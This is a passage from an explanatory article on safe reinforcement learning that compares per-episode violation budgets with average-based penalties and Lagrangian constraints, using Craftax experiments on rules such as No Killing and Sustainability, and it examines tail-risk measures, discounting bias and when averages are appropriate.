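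### A budget for every episode

Suppose that two agents both average a return of 34. One violates a rule once in every episode. The other is clean nine times and commits ten violations in the tenth episode:

| | One violation every time | Nine clean episodes, then ten violations |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 34 | 34 |
| Average violations | 1 | 1 |
| Average score with a penalty of 1 per violation | 33 | 33 |
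| Meets an average limit of 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Average score with a budget of 1 in each episode | 34 | 30.6 |

The first three methods can't distinguish these agents, because they depend only on the two averages. The fourth method can. It uses a *utility*, a function that turns the outcome of a whole episode into one score. In simplified form, with a budget of k violations, the utility is

u = return if violations ≤ k, otherwise 0

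With k = 1, the first agent scores 34 every time. The second scores 34 in nine episodes and 0 in the tenth, which averages 30.6. (The agents in the experiments also paid a charge of 1 for each violation within the budget, which would lower the first agent's score to 33.)

The agents' scores depend on whether the designer averages the outcomes before or after applying u. If the designer averages first, both agents have an average return of 34 and an average of one violation, so both score 34. Researchers call this order *scalarised expected returns*, or SER. Applying u to each episode before averaging gives *expected scalarised returns*, or ESR. The order affects the score when the utility has a cut-off, but not when it is a weighted sum.

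*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average power use and speed. A patient undergoes a treatment once, so the chance that it goes well matters more than the average outcome for all patients.

### From a final score to a reward at every step

A reinforcement learning agent needs rewards as it goes along, but the utility scores a whole episode. The solution is to calculate the utility of the totals so far and pay the agent the change at each step:

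step reward = u(totals after the step) − u(totals before the step)

Here is an invented episode with a budget of 1, leaving out the small charge:

| Event | Return so far | Violations so far | Utility | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a task worth 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Kills a creature, earning 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Completes a task worth 5 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Kills another, earning nothing | 9 | 2 | 0 | −9 |
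| Completes a task worth 3 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The step rewards add up to 0, which is the utility of the whole episode. The intermediate values cancel out, as in potential-based shaping. But here the final utility remains and is all that the agent maximises, so the best policy can change.

The second kill lowers the agent's utility by 9 because it wipes out everything the agent has earned, but a third would not lower it further. Under this simple utility, an agent that has exceeded its budget has no reason to avoid more kills, much like Neufeld and colleagues' merchant under a single penalty.

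The agent therefore has to know what it has already done. A creature next to the agent looks the same whether the agent has killed none or one, but the right action may differ. Vamplew and Foale (2026) show this in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* with a two-step task that has two objectives and a utility equal to the lower total. The first step adds 4 to one objective at random, and the second lets the agent add 4 to either. An agent that sees its totals adds to the lower one and always scores 4, while an agent that doesn't see them chooses the wrong objective half the time and averages 2.

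They also point out that such an agent needs its reward signal even after training. In Craftax the game can supply the totals indefinitely, but a robot with a budget of violations would need a working violation detector for as long as people used it. If the detector won't be available later, Vamplew and Foale recommend training the agent without it, because the best policy may be different. In a version of their task with a safe alternative worth 3 on both objectives, an agent that can't see its totals should take the alternative.

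### No Killing on average

The rule against killing conflicts with the task. An agent without constraints earned an average return of 37.1 and killed a passive creature in 95% of its episodes. When the researchers pushed violations close to zero, returns fell to between 30.9 and 31.9, whichever method they used. Strict compliance reduced the return by about 16%, but the agents were clearly still playing, unlike the NormGym agents that mostly waited under heavy penalties.

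At looser settings, too, the methods had the same frontier of average return against average violations. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley expected this, because each point on that frontier is reachable with some weighted sum. If the per-episode method had beaten that frontier, they would have suspected they had tuned the other methods badly.

The fixed penalty did very well under strict enforcement, with a return of 31.8 and violations in about 1% of episodes. The per-episode utility with a budget of zero had a return of 30.9 and almost never violated the rule. The number of violations can't be negative, so an average near zero already means that nearly every episode has none. A per-episode method is more useful when the designer tolerates some violations but wants to prevent many from occurring in the same episode.

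### The worst tenth of episodes

To measure this, the researchers took the 10% of episodes with the most violations and averaged their counts. This is a form of *conditional value at risk*, a measure that also has uses in finance. They compared three agents with similar returns, over about 2,400 episodes each:

| Agent | Average return | Episodes with more than one violation | Worst tenth, average violations |
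|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The budget agent's worst tenth of episodes consists of the 0.4% of all episodes that have two violations and another 9.6% that have one, so the average is (0.4 × 2 + 9.6 × 1) / 10 = 1.04. An agent that kills once in about half its episodes can't score below 1 on this measure, because every episode in its worst tenth includes a kill.

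The budget agent went over budget in about 10 episodes and the Lagrangian in about 31. This difference is statistically significant but small, and for most purposes the Lagrangian kept within the budget too.

The weighted sum did much worse, but part of the gap comes from which agents were compared. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley consider the comparison generous to the weighted sum because its return is slightly higher. But on a shared frontier, a higher return comes with more violations, and this agent killed nearly twice as often per step as the budget agent. Another weighted-sum agent, with a return of 32.9, had a worst-tenth figure of 1.18. Interpolating linearly between the two weighted-sum agents gives about 1.7 at the budget agent's return of 34.2. That is still well above the budget agent's 1.04, but the gap is little more than half the size of the one in the table.

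The budget agent might also have had an advantage because it could see its totals. To check this, the researchers gave the same information to a weighted-sum agent. It earned 32.5, close to the ordinary weighted-sum agent's 32.9, and had a worst tenth of 1.12. It gave up more return than the budget agent and still had slightly worse bad episodes. This makes sense because a weighted sum penalizes the second violation as much as the first, so the count so far doesn't affect the best action.

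Raising the budget from 1 to 2 and then 4 increased violations in the worst tenth of episodes from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10, while the return fell slightly, from 34.2 to 34.0 and 33.2. The researchers explain that most of the incentive to break the rule comes from the first violation. That fits a game that rewards each achievement only once, but it can't be the whole explanation. The unconstrained agent killed roughly two creatures per episode, judging by its rate per step, and had a return of 37.1. An agent allowed four kills could have copied most of its play, so the training probably failed to find the best policy for the larger budgets.

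### The other two rules

Under Sustainability, the unconstrained agent over-harvested by about five units per episode. At a return of about 34.5, the budget agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, while the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73. This gap is much larger than under No Killing.

The researchers add that the budget agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%. The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with the budget agent's average for its worst tenth of episodes, which would be at least 2 if 10% of its episodes had two or more violations. The numbers fit if 10% is the share of episodes with any violation, although averaging over very uneven training runs could also produce them. If the first explanation is right, the budget agent also violated the rule far less often overall, so the gap between the agents reflects a lower average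 as well as a more even spread.

Agents made little use of the budget under this rule. One violation raised the return by only about 1.1, barely more than the penalty of 1, compared with about 2.5 under No Killing. One of the training runs also collapsed.

Proportional Force did not test the methods because there were almost no violations to prevent. The unconstrained agent struck first only about once in 70,000 steps. The rule also depends only on distance, so killing an archer who is already shooting from far away counts as striking first.

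This rule, Proportional Force, exposed a weakness in another version of the per-episode method. The researchers fitted a utility to judgements about pairs of outcomes instead of writing it by hand, and they generated the judgements with a rule of their own. Under No Killing, the fitted utility performed about as well as the handwritten one. Under Proportional Force, no episode in the data had more than one violation. The fitted utility gave a high-scoring episode −26.2 for one violation and −21.9 for three, so an agent trained on it would do better to commit three violations than one.

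### How firm the result is

The researchers trained each agent only three times, in one game. Their tables also appear to give different figures for how often the budget agent killed anything under No Killing, 48% of episodes in one and 56% in the other. The second table gives 48% for the Lagrangian, so one figure may be in the wrong row.

Discounting causes a larger problem. The step rewards add up to the final utility only if later rewards count in full, but the agents trained with γ = 0.99. Suppose the first four events in the invented episode happen on steps 10, 20, 30 and 200. Discounted to the start of the episode, the gains are worth 7.2 and the loss of 9 only 1.2, so an episode with a true utility of 0 appears to be worth 6. The agent still faces the full loss when it is about to kill the second creature, but it has too little reason to avoid getting into that position. Singh, Ghasemi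 and Crowley estimate the bias at up to 3 or 4 points of return. That is at least as large as the difference between the budget agent and the unconstrained one, so their finding that the agent loses no extra return under the per-episode budget is less precise than it sounds.

Results from other environments suggest that Craftax was a fairly easy case. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the worst tenth of episodes for five standard safe-learning methods in simulated navigation. The budget was 25 units of safety cost per episode, and the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times that budget. One method averaged 19 units across all episodes, which was within the budget, but 139 in its worst tenth.

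Tetteh and Fleming also tested a design based on *Sauté RL*, the comparison that Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley leave for future work. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent its remaining budget as part of the state and penalizes it heavily at every step after the budget runs out. In theory, as the penalty grows, the best policy approaches one that never exceeds the budget. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation task, however, stronger penalties brought the return close to zero while the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

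In simulated running and walking, several methods, including ordinary Lagrangians with a stricter limit, brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget without a collapse in return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Craftax meets that condition, since an agent that almost never kills keeps 84% of the return.

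### When an average is the right measure

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley accept averages for quantities such as power or bandwidth, where low use on one day makes up for high use on another. They argue that ethical harms are different because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another.

That is true, but it doesn't by itself support setting a budget for each episode. In the example with ten episodes, both agents commit ten violations. If each violation kills a different creature, ten creatures die either way, and the average correctly reflects this. A per-episode budget ranks the agent that kills one creature in every episode above the agent that does no harm in nine episodes out of ten. That ranking needs a further justification, such as that ten harms together are worse than ten separate ones. This is plausible if the same person suffers all ten, or if the damage compounds.

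The designer also has to decide what counts as an episode. In a game this is obvious, but a post office clerk's episode could be a customer, a shift or a year. Mertens and colleagues show how much the period can matter, using an example in which three workers share three tasks involving a toxic substance. Harm rises steeply at a dose of around 25 in a day or 400 in a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker receives an average dose of 17.5 a day and the next most skilled receives 28. Keeping everyone's daily dose below 25 therefore means giving that task to the most skilled worker every day, but that worker then receives 525 over a 30-day month, well above 400.
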